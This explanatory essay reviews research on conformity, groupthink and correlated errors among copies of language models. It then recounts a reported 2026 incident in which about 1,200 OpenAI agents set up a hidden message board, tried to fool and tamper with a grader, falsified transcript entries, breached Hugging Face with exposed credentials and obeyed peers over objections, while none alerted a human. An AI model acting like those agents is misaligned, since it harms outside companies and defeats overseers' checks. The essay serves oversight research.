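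The voting results are better evidence, though they also have limits. Bito and colleagues repeated each condition 120 times, but they ran most of the models at settings that remove nearly all randomness, so the repetitions are far from 120 independent observations. The question of which fruit to display also has no correct answer, and giving way on it is ordinary courtesy. To show that models sacrifice accuracy for approval, researchers would need to compare named and secret answers to questions that have correct answers, as Deutsch and Gerard tried to do with people.

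### What remains when an agent gives in

Groupthink hides correct answers that members still hold, so it matters whether a model that gives in has lost its original answer. Ni and Zou looked for traces of that answer inside four models, using questions that take two steps to work out. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, an agent has to get from the church to Spain and then to Madrid, but nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. After the agent answered correctly alone, three scripted peers stated a wrong answer, such as Rome. As the agent began its second answer, Ni and Zou checked whether the unspoken step, Spain, was still there. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates the words a model's internal state is leading toward.

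| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Trace of the original step, visible | Trace of the original step, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The trace measures how much more often the original step appeared among the lens's top 100 words than an unrelated step did, so zero would mean no difference. In three of the four models, the trace was clearly present in agents that had just stated the majority's answer. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's earlier answer, the trace was present in all four. In the two Qwen models, artificially strengthening the original step sometimes brought the original answer back.

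This resembles Schlesinger's position in the Bay of Pigs meetings, but Ni and Zou warn that a model can represent a step without believing the answer it leads to. The question mentions the church, so a model may compute "Spain" again each time it reads the question. Still, the result shows that an agent can state the majority's answer while its internal state contains the information needed for the correct one. In that case, counting matching answers would overstate how much the agents agree.

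Hiding the earlier answer also made three of the models give in more often, with the largest increase in Qwen3.5-4B. Deutsch and Gerard's students likewise conformed less after writing their judgments down. But Llama gave in less often when its earlier answer was hidden, so keeping the answer visible does not reliably prevent conformity.

### Copies in real discussions

Reid and colleagues caution that conformity may change when agents have real stakes. Scripted participants also never explain themselves or respond, whereas in *Who Convinced Whom?* three copies of one model read and answered one another's messages. The researchers made some agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before they could write any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4 percent of the answers that changed during debate had already changed by then, compared with 22.3 percent when agents reflected alone. An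 agent may therefore write its explanation after it has already changed its answer, which makes transcripts a poor guide to why agents agree.

The experiment also tested what made a message influential. For the same model, the other agents' reasoning had about twice the effect of their bare answers. In all three models tested, telling an agent that a source had a strong track record mattered more than calling the source a professor. Both results favor informational influence. When the researchers switched labels to present another agent's message as the receiving agent's own earlier opinion, the message became much more persuasive. A system that presents messages from other copies as an agent's own could therefore give them extra weight.

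Debate improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over a simple vote. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after agents reflected alone for the same number of rounds. When a group split two to one and later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found stronger effects in teams of agents that all used the same small model. Agents adopted their peers' most common answer up to 85.5 percent of the time, and teams often discarded a member's correct answer. The paper calls this "peer-induced groupthink." *GILCID*, which tested groupthink theory on groups of AI agents, also reports "human-like groupthink dynamics," including pressure to conform. A private-answer test would reveal the discarded answers, but a cascade could equally explain why teams discarded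 them. To find out why agents change their answers, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares agents that reflect alone, agents that see only their peers' answers, and agents that also see their peers' reasoning.

### Seeking approval and needing it

A model behaves as if it seeks approval if, given the same evidence, it agrees more readily when agreement would win approval. Bito and colleagues found this in up to five of six models, on a question where nothing was at stake. The other experiments test this less directly. Soffer and colleagues' colored groups influenced answers even though no one would react to those answers afterwards, and a model can give an expert's opinion too much weight without seeking the expert's approval.

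None of these experiments shows that a model needs approval. A model trained on human writing could vote the way people do in front of colleagues without having anything like their reason for it. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether the conformity they found is imitation or a learned strategy of giving agreeable answers. Even if agents in an AI version of Turner and colleagues' music experiment conformed less when given an excuse for failure, that would show only that models resemble people in one more respect.

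Llama 3.1 8B's behavior also varied more than a general need for approval would suggest. It hardly responded to any of Bito and colleagues' changes, conformed at most 16.9 percent of the time to Soffer and colleagues' unlabeled majorities, and gave in 90 percent of the time to Ni and Zou's scripted peers. The comparison is only suggestive, because these tests used different questions and prompts, and people's conformity also varies with the situation. Still, the variation fits habits triggered by particular wording better than a single underlying drive.

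Whether a group gives up correct answers through imitation or anxiety matters little for predicting its mistakes, because it is equally wrong either way. The distinction matters more for preventing them, because a company can delete the sentence about a performance review from a copy's prompt, but a manager can't remove an employee's wish for acceptance.

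## How often do copies of a model make the same mistake?

Copies of a model that answer separately share most of their mistakes. In one measurement, their errors had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Even models from rival companies give the same wrong answers far more often than expected by chance, so copies are an extreme case of a general tendency among language models.

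### Different models, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice exam questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Exam writers make some wrong options tempting on purpose, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than chance.

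When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for which company made them. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, with a different measure of similarity, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Some pairs in Kim and colleagues' study almost always agreed when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

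Kohli measured how such overlap affects a panel of nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and their unanimous answers were wrong 9 percent of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items and the best single model on 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best model clearly beat the majority vote. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent voters on the same tasks, although those people came from the same pool that produced the answer key.

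The result is similar for models that answer questions about images. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 such models were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the questions.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports the scores of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 percent right, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. However, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only 74.6 percent, so a law firm that didn't know which model was best would have gained from voting. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does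 not help is therefore a little too strong.

A vote can only pick an answer that some member gave. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) uses this to derive a limit on a group's accuracy. If all the models in a group are wrong on the same 5 percent of questions, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 95 percent. The average correlation between pairs of models does not determine the share of questions that all of them get wrong, just as it does not determine a majority's accuracy.

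The June version of the paper reported that all 67 of its models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions. A September correction on the project's web page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026), traced all 17 to errors in the evaluation. Sixteen were due to faulty grading, including some reference answers in a form, such as "864 inches²," that no model's response could match. The other was due to a truncated answer. The corrected number is zero, so these questions revealed no blind spot shared by all 67 models. The page concludes that the real difficulty in combining models is knowing which one to trust.

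When an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the true answer appears to make the same mistake, which looks just like a shared blind spot. Some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured may come from such errors, and the only way to tell is to read the questions.

### Why a checker from another family helped so little

Companies often have one model check another, and may choose a checker from a different family in the hope that it will fail on different questions. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families. Each model separately judged the same true and false claims, and the researchers measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted.

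This comparison used probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's activations whether a claim is true. The two kinds of probe, mass-mean and logistic, differ in how they separate true claims from false ones.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
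| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

False agreement barely changed because only about half of it comes from correlation, and the rest from chance overlap. Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. By chance alone, both would accept the same 4 percent. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors adds 5.8 percentage points, which brings false agreement to 9.8 percent. Switching to a checker from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, but false agreement only falls to 8.2 percent. If both models instead accepted only 10 percent of false claims and the correlation stayed at 0.36, false agreement would fall to 4.2 percent.

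The measured improvement was even smaller than in this example. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models appeared only in mixed pairs. They were also less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement due to correlation fell from 4.9 to 3.8 percent with mass-mean probes, while false agreement due to chance rose from 4.9 to 5.1 percent. With logistic probes, the total was 8.4 percent either way. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5 to 29 percent. A company choosing a checker should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to its family.

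Using probes to look inside the models did not make their errors more independent. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the models' own yes-or-no answers. In a typical pair, the less accurate probe caught only about 40 percent of the better probe's mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But the method can't distinguish a model that accepts only the false claim from one that accepts only the true claim, so it gives only a minimum for shared errors. On three sets of questions, typically between 8 and 37 percent of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the method could prove only that 2 to 11 percent was.

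### One model asked many times

Copies share all their weights, so their errors should overlap more than those of merely related models. The available measurements fit this, but only Chen's includes repeated answers from one model.

| Study | Different families | Same family | One model, asked repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.39 | 0.44 | not tested |
| Bugaud | 0.53 | 0.67 | not tested |
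| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.26 | 0.36 | not tested |
| Chen | 0.42 (not sorted by family) | not tested | 0.80 |

The studies used different questions, so the figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. Chen compared repeated answers from the most accurate model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. At a correlation of 0.80, nine copies are worth about 1.2 independent members, and adding more copies can never raise that above 1.25. Nine different models with a correlation of 0.42 would be worth about 2.1. In practice, a vote of three different models was right 2.7 percentage points more often than a vote of three answers from the best model. The September correction does not mention these comparisons, so they are less certain than they appear in the table.

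For copies with the same context, ρ is the share of the variation between right and wrong answers that depends on which question is asked. The rest comes from the random sampling of each copy's words. A ρ of 0.80 therefore means that the model gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, which leaves little for another copy to correct.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected eight separate answers to each of 1,171 problems from each of eight open models. He measured, among other things, how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. He could switch step-by-step reasoning on and off in the two Qwen3 models without changing their weights.

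| Type of question | Wrong answers that matched, reasoning off | Wrong answers that matched, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59–65% | 74–77% |
| Mathematics with open answers | 10–38% | 19–59% |

If the copies had chosen at random among the wrong options, their answers would have matched 33 percent of the time on one of the multiple-choice tests and 11 percent on the other. On open-ended math problems, wrong answers vary more, which makes a vote more likely to pick the right one. If a third of the copies find the right answer and the others all make different mistakes, the right answer still wins.

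Althoubi also measured how many errors a vote among eight copies could remove. On one set of mathematics problems, the vote removed about a quarter of the errors. On the other four sets, it removed 16 percent of errors for models that reasoned before answering and 9 percent for models that did not. Most of the mistakes were therefore systematic, not random.

A majority vote can even score slightly lower than a single run. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), the majority answer from three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4 on questions about videos, while a single run scored 78.5. The same misreadings recurred across runs, such as counting one person twice because they appeared in two shots.

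Agreement among copies is also a poor sign that they are right. Althoubi describes a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 answered hard science questions 50 times each. When more than 80 percent of its answers to a question agreed, they were wrong 48 percent of the time. That figure is rough because graduate students ran the model and did not record its exact version. Althoubi also describes a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, in which a standard method of detecting errors from disagreement did worse than chance on questions where all of a model's answers were wrong in the same way.

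*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses repeated answers to split a model's error into bias, which recurs across answers, and variance, which changes between them. Its main score is the share of error that is variance. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that a model that answers every question correctly eight times out of nine gets the highest possible score, as if it were completely erratic. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125 out of 1. The objection is fair if the score is meant to measure how erratic a model is, but the score is still a rough guide to what voting can fix, since a vote among copies would correct the first model's errors and not the second's.

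### Different instructions and documents

Telling copies to approach a problem in different ways seems like an easy way to add variety. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in a competition with 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. Eight copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b worked on each problem and then voted. In the mixed teams, some copies had instructions to try small cases first, work backwards, or identify the type of problem before solving it.

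Teams with identical instructions solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, and the mixed teams solved between 38 and 40. Each mixture had only one run, and the identical teams' scores ranged from 34 to 42, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The new instructions also tended to make copies less accurate, which would offset any gain from variety. Nitarach argues that variety didn't help because the copies' errors were already uncorrelated. But his formula for the correlation gives −1/(N − 1) for N copies whatever they answer, so it cannot support that explanation.

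Kohli's results suggest that small changes in wording would not help much either. When he reworded the prompt, listed the possible answers in reverse order or increased the randomness of the models' answers, the nine-model panel was still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 independent voters. But he gave every model the same version each time, so he did not test giving them different prompts.

Giving copies different documents can help more, because a document may contain a fact that the model never learned or learned wrongly. In the hidden-profile experiments, copies often failed to mention such facts but could use them once they had them. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how much one agent's document can help a whole group. Giving correct information to one agent produced 48 to 81 percent of the improvement from giving it to three agents on one set of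 questions, and 27 to 50 percent on another.

False information spread too, though usually less. One misinformed agent caused 25 to 28 percent of the damage that three did on the first set, and 8 to 35 percent on the other. When only one agent had false information, a debate never did significantly better than a simple vote, and on ethics questions it did worse with all three models tested. In a debate, the misinformed agent can persuade agents who would otherwise outvote it. A memory file should have a similar effect to a document, because a copy reads both as part of its context.

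### Debate and review among copies

Debate helps copies less when they all have the same information. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that debate leaves agents' belief in the correct answer unchanged on average from one round to the next. If so, a debate should on average be no more accurate than a vote on the agents' separate answers. The proof does not cover debates in which an agent looks up a new fact or runs a calculation.

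In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), committees of two or three agents discussed 50 questions from an international opinion survey. Agents changed their chosen option in only 4.1 to 5.2 percent of turns, whether the committee used a single model, models from one family or models from several families. Mixing families changed what the agents said but not which option they chose, and private instructions to oppose another member made little difference. The paper suggests giving members different information or tools instead, but did not test this. The survey questions had no correct answers, so the study could measure how often agents changed their positions but not their accuracy.

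Experiments on questions with correct answers have also found little benefit from mixing models in a debate. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that mixed teams occasionally did better than the best team of copies, but not by much. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), mixed groups frequently converged on wrong answers, and accuracy often fell as the debate went on.

A weak model can considerably lower a mixed team's accuracy. In *The Cost of Consensus*, a team of five copies of a Qwen model and five of a Llama model solved 33.7 percent of a set of hard arithmetic problems after debate, while ten copies of the Qwen model solved 58.8 percent. Debate was probably not the main reason, because another mixed team scored 14.0 points below its comparison team of copies when its members debated and 10.8 points below when they only corrected their own work. Chen's three-model vote did better than repeated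 answers from one model, probably because the three models were about equally accurate.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, copies generally did better when they reviewed their own answers alone than when they debated, and the mixed teams' debates used two to three times as much text as solitary review. But a model may still be bad at finding its own mistakes. Suppose two copies each err on 15 percent of questions, with a correlation of 0.80 between their errors. If the second copy answers the questions independently as a check, it will also be wrong on 83 percent of those that the first got wrong. A different model that is just as accurate, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.42 with the first copy's, would be wrong on 51 percent of them.

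Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used models to grade one another. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A copy that graded another copy this way would approve nearly all of the other copy's systematic errors.

Real reviewers can read the work, run the program or look up a source, rather than just answer the question again, and spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding one. But Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing than when both judge the same claims separately, though they did not measure this.

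### Will stronger models have fewer blind spots?

Improving a model can make its mistakes fewer but more alike, so an organization of copies may not outgrow its blind spots as the model gets better. When Althoubi switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, the share of problems that they got wrong more than half the time fell from 37 to 14 percent on average, but their remaining wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons. This increase did not come only from reasoning having removed the easier problems, because wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning when he considered only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without it. This held in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

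Kohli found a similar effect across different models. Asking his panel to reason step by step raised the correlation between its members' errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Here the panel's accuracy also fell, from 72.0 to 69.2 percent.

An invented example shows why a stronger model can be safer even though a second copy catches a smaller share of its mistakes.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
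| Questions one copy gets wrong | 20% | 5% |
| Correlation between two copies' errors | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Questions both copies get wrong | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| One copy's errors that the other shares | 52% | 81% |

The stronger model leaves fewer than half as many shared errors as the weaker one, but its second copy catches only about a fifth of the first copy's mistakes, compared with nearly half for the weaker model. A manager who judged the review process by how seldom it found problems might think it was working well. If the company gave the stronger copies ten times as much work, they would leave about four times as many shared errors in total as the weaker copies did.

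Some of the rise in correlation may be an artifact of faulty answer keys. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from questions where the key is wrong, and good models are all marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. This could also affect Althoubi's comparison, because reasoning would lead more copies to that correct answer. The evidence that reasoning reduces copies' errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes their errors more alike.

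Extra copies will have less to correct as each one improves. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* identifies a level of single-agent performance above which adding agents is unlikely to help. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 percent of the setups tested on two benchmarks, one for fixing software and the other for working in a computer terminal. Extra agents may not help above the threshold because the remaining errors are shared, because few errors are left, or because coordination creates new ones.

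## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: about 1,200 AI agents and one false belief

The experiments so far mostly used small groups and tasks that researchers had chosen. In July 2026, a much larger group of AI agents formed without anyone planning it. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

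That mistake looks more like a shared blind spot than groupthink, because the agents relied on the same misleading sources. Social influence probably mattered more in their decision to attack, but it is hard to separate from their common interests and the model's training to collaborate.

The fullest account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning each agent wrote before it acted. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day as their report.

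### How stuck agents found one another

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back data called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness could not lead to the flag. The test's creators estimate that this problem affects 30 to 40 percent of the software.

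On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

The agents that found the board were mostly stuck on their tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI, these made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. The 1,200 were therefore a small and unusual fraction of the agents launched, and we can't infer from their behavior how often a typical copy would have done the same.

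Being copies seems to have helped the agents work together. They often understood very terse messages immediately. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents also appear to have separately invented the same kind of personal mailbox, about five hours apart.

The agents played different roles, however. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and far more time left, and the new agent became a coordinator. While active, it sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it.

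### The check that did not exist

Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned a perfect score. But they believed that a grader would also read each agent's transcript and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

The agents therefore treated the right answer as dangerous. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag, because they expected the grader to find the flag in its transcript, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to make their solutions appear legitimate, to interfere with the grading or to alter their records. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified entries, all of them apparently small tests.

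This work probably accounted for most of the board's activity from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face. It led to the attack because agents hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the grader worked. OpenAI calls the effort "a failed metagame," meaning that the agents were trying to outwit the test instead of doing it, and notes that it did not raise their scores.

The agents had good reasons for their mistake. Under their instructions, they could use only the specified weakness and would fail if they used another approach. After reaching the internet, some also read the published ExploitGym paper and code, which describe a check on how an agent obtained its flag. They understood these sources correctly, but OpenAI had set up its own version differently.

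Other agents learned about the check from the board. In one message, an agent wrote, "PAPER SAYS FLAG CAPTURE NECESSARY NOT SUFFICIENT," and warned that a flag obtained the easy way might fail. The board's founder was less tentative and told its successor that the grader was "STRICT_CAUSAL," meaning that the grader would trace how an agent had obtained its flag.

Agents that had read the paper were like Dietrich and List's jurors, who all hear the same misleading witness. Those that relied on the board were under informational influence. But a skeptical agent that ignored the board and checked the paper would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion, so agreement among hundreds of agents added almost nothing to the evidence.

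The error did not depend on the agents being copies. A human hacker with the same instructions and the same paper might well have made it too, so it came mainly from the agents' context, not their weights. The agents also seem to have assumed that the grader would not read their reasoning, and this is a better candidate for a blind spot that came from training. They planned how to disguise their actions in the transcripts but discussed these plans openly in their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned not to worry about a grader seeing it. The agents may also have picked up this assumption from the paper.

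Groupthink would require agents to have doubted the check but kept quiet. The reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote suggests otherwise, since agents worried in private about the same grader that they discussed on the board. One agent, considering a different trick, expected that it "would fail strict judge." This reasoning is the closest available evidence to private answers, but the agents wrote much of it after reading the board, so it can't show what they would have believed without the board.

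### Why other theories did not last

The agents corrected some of their other mistakes quickly. The virtual computers they worked on occasionally crashed and returned to an earlier state. Agents badly wanted to know why, because they hoped that a reset would let them swap their target software for an easier version. An early theory was that the machines were running short of memory. It lost support when many agents reported resets on machines that had been using little.

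Another agent decided, on very little evidence, that the resets came at regular intervals and predicted when the next wave would arrive. The wave did not come, and other agents soon rejected the theory. They then built automatic monitors to record exactly when resets happened.

This correction did not make the agents more careful in general. After two large waves, an agent again thought it had spotted a pattern and persuaded others to speed up their plans before the next wave, which also did not arrive when expected.

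The agents could test a theory about resets because those still running could see what happened and report it. They could not test their belief about the grader this way, because an agent was graded only after it submitted its answer, and submitting ended its run. An agent that gave up and submitted its flag would have passed, but it could not have told the others that it had.

Agents noticed this problem and tried to solve it. Some arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after their own runs had ended. The most successful attempt revealed part of the command that started the grader, but the agents seem not to have achieved their more ambitious goals, such as learning whether an agent had passed. These experiments could also put an agent's own score at risk. The agent that first suggested them canceled its own experiment minutes before submitting, because it judged that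 the risk outweighed the benefit.

The belief also discouraged agents from testing it, because an agent that thought seeing the flag would ruin its good chances had a reason not to look. A single report of a pass might have ended the project, much as one published trial can break a wrong cascade among the farmers, but no agent could publish one. Many of the agents stopped running at the same time early on July 12, probably because something outside the group shut them down, so it is unclear whether they would eventually have discovered the mistake.

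Copies with the same weights openly contradicted one another about resets but kept the false belief about the grader for days. This contrast suggests that the group lacked feedback more than it lacked a willingness to disagree.

### Joining the attack

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. After another agent reproduced and posted the result, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to help.

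Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share taking part rose rapidly from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, although some may have joined only briefly. The surge followed a demonstration that the method worked, which would give an agent a reason to join even if it did not care what its peers thought. But by then the board was also full of messages about the attack, so the timing fits conformity too.

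To find out why agents joined, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
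| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

About 60 percent joined mainly to learn about the grader, and about 30 percent mainly to find solutions or records. Most of the agents therefore seem to have joined to pursue a goal they already had. But the table has no category for agents that joined because everyone else had, so it can't show how common that was.

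*Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which investigated the attack from its own logs, reached a somewhat different conclusion: the agents had inferred that it stored solutions and were trying to cheat. The classification supports that as a common aim, but the agents' reasoning suggests that the grader mattered more. Most of the intruders probably already had the right answers, which would be hard to guess from the break-in alone.

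The figures in the table are also rough, because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications in detail. In their experience, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worried that it might exaggerate how well the agents had coordinated. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, so it was judging the motives of a group that included its own copies, and it might have found an excuse convincing for the same reason the agents did.

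### Pressure to make sacrifices

The best evidence of social pressure comes from how agents were recruited for experiments that could ruin a volunteer's chances on its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little time left and persuade them to take part. One agent agreed and then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent urged it to honor its commitment because the result would help "save hundreds."

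The reluctant agent wrote in its reasoning that it did not want to throw away its remaining time, but concluded that "continuity and fairness says go." It appears to have gone ahead, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this. Another agent still had a great deal of time left when others told it, "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW." It eventually agreed, reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero.

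These appeals worked partly because of the false belief. Recruiters could tell a poisoned agent that it had nothing to lose, since the grader would fail it anyway. But such an agent had already seen the flag and could have submitted it for a perfect score. So some of what looks like altruism came from agents misjudging what they gave up by helping.

The agents' behavior was probably not all a mistake. They freely shared tools and discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who was not part of the investigation, said in Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* that he would not have expected this degree of altruism from agents a year earlier.

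Sometimes an agent simply obeyed another. OpenAI describes one that wanted to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that it should not harm a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent dropped its objection and welcomed the message as "authorization," although the other had no authority to give it. It resembles the agents in Ni and Zou's experiment that repeated whatever their coordinator told them to say.

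### Objections and silence

Agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is among the clearest statements of conformity the investigators published. In groupthink as Janis described it, members believed in their own morality, whereas this agent saw the problem and continued anyway.

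A few agents refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. OpenAI mentions several that "walked away," including one that called the attack "clearly unethical." Some took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

Objections could also change what other agents did. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered writing to the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. In a different case, though, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and went ahead when none arrived.

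No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting the problem was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. This silence is weak evidence of the kind of loyalty that leads cohesive groups of people to keep problems from outsiders, because an agent working alone might not have reported anything either, and nobody has tested that for this model.

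### Common interest, training and imitation

Agents can cooperate closely without pressure if they want the same thing. Most of these agents faced tasks that seemed impossible, and one general way of fooling the grader would have helped them all. Common interest explains why they shared their work and divided it up, but not why an agent with plenty of time left would give up its own attempt for the others, unless it believed it had already failed.

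Training is another possible explanation. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and talk to one another when they have a tool for it. It found that agents without the tool had occasionally improvised their own channels during training, and that training had then reinforced the habit. More serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply over one training run that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI believes the habit began as a generalization from the collaboration it had intended to teach.

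Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, found some support for this when they recreated parts of the incident with publicly available models. The models rarely asked other agents for help, but did so much more often when the researchers told them, in one added line of instructions, that they had been trained to collaborate. That line may also have worked as a request to collaborate, so it is only a crude stand-in for training. Another limitation is that the other agents in the experiment were simulated.

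In another of their tests, the model GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents only 2 percent of the time, even after seeing obvious signs of them. GLM 5.3 did so 92 percent of the time and often then shared what it had found. Two versions of a model can therefore differ greatly in how often they consider other agents. People in an organization also differ in this, but copies of one model would mostly share the same tendency.

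Copies may also continue a bad plan that they would rarely have started. Wu, Ying and colleagues tested this with 20 scenarios in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). On normal tasks, agents carried out a prohibited, harmful action in 0 to 5 percent of runs, depending on the setup. When they took over work in which an unsafe plan was already under way, they did so in 40 to 95 percent of runs. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same action directly.

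If the result carries over to message boards, a few agents with a bad idea could be enough to lead hundreds of others to follow it. But Wu and colleagues presented the plan as earlier work that the agent was resuming, and agents may find that more persuasive than a message from a peer. In the debate experiments described earlier, models gave another agent's message extra weight when researchers presented it as the models' own earlier opinion.

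### The missing comparison

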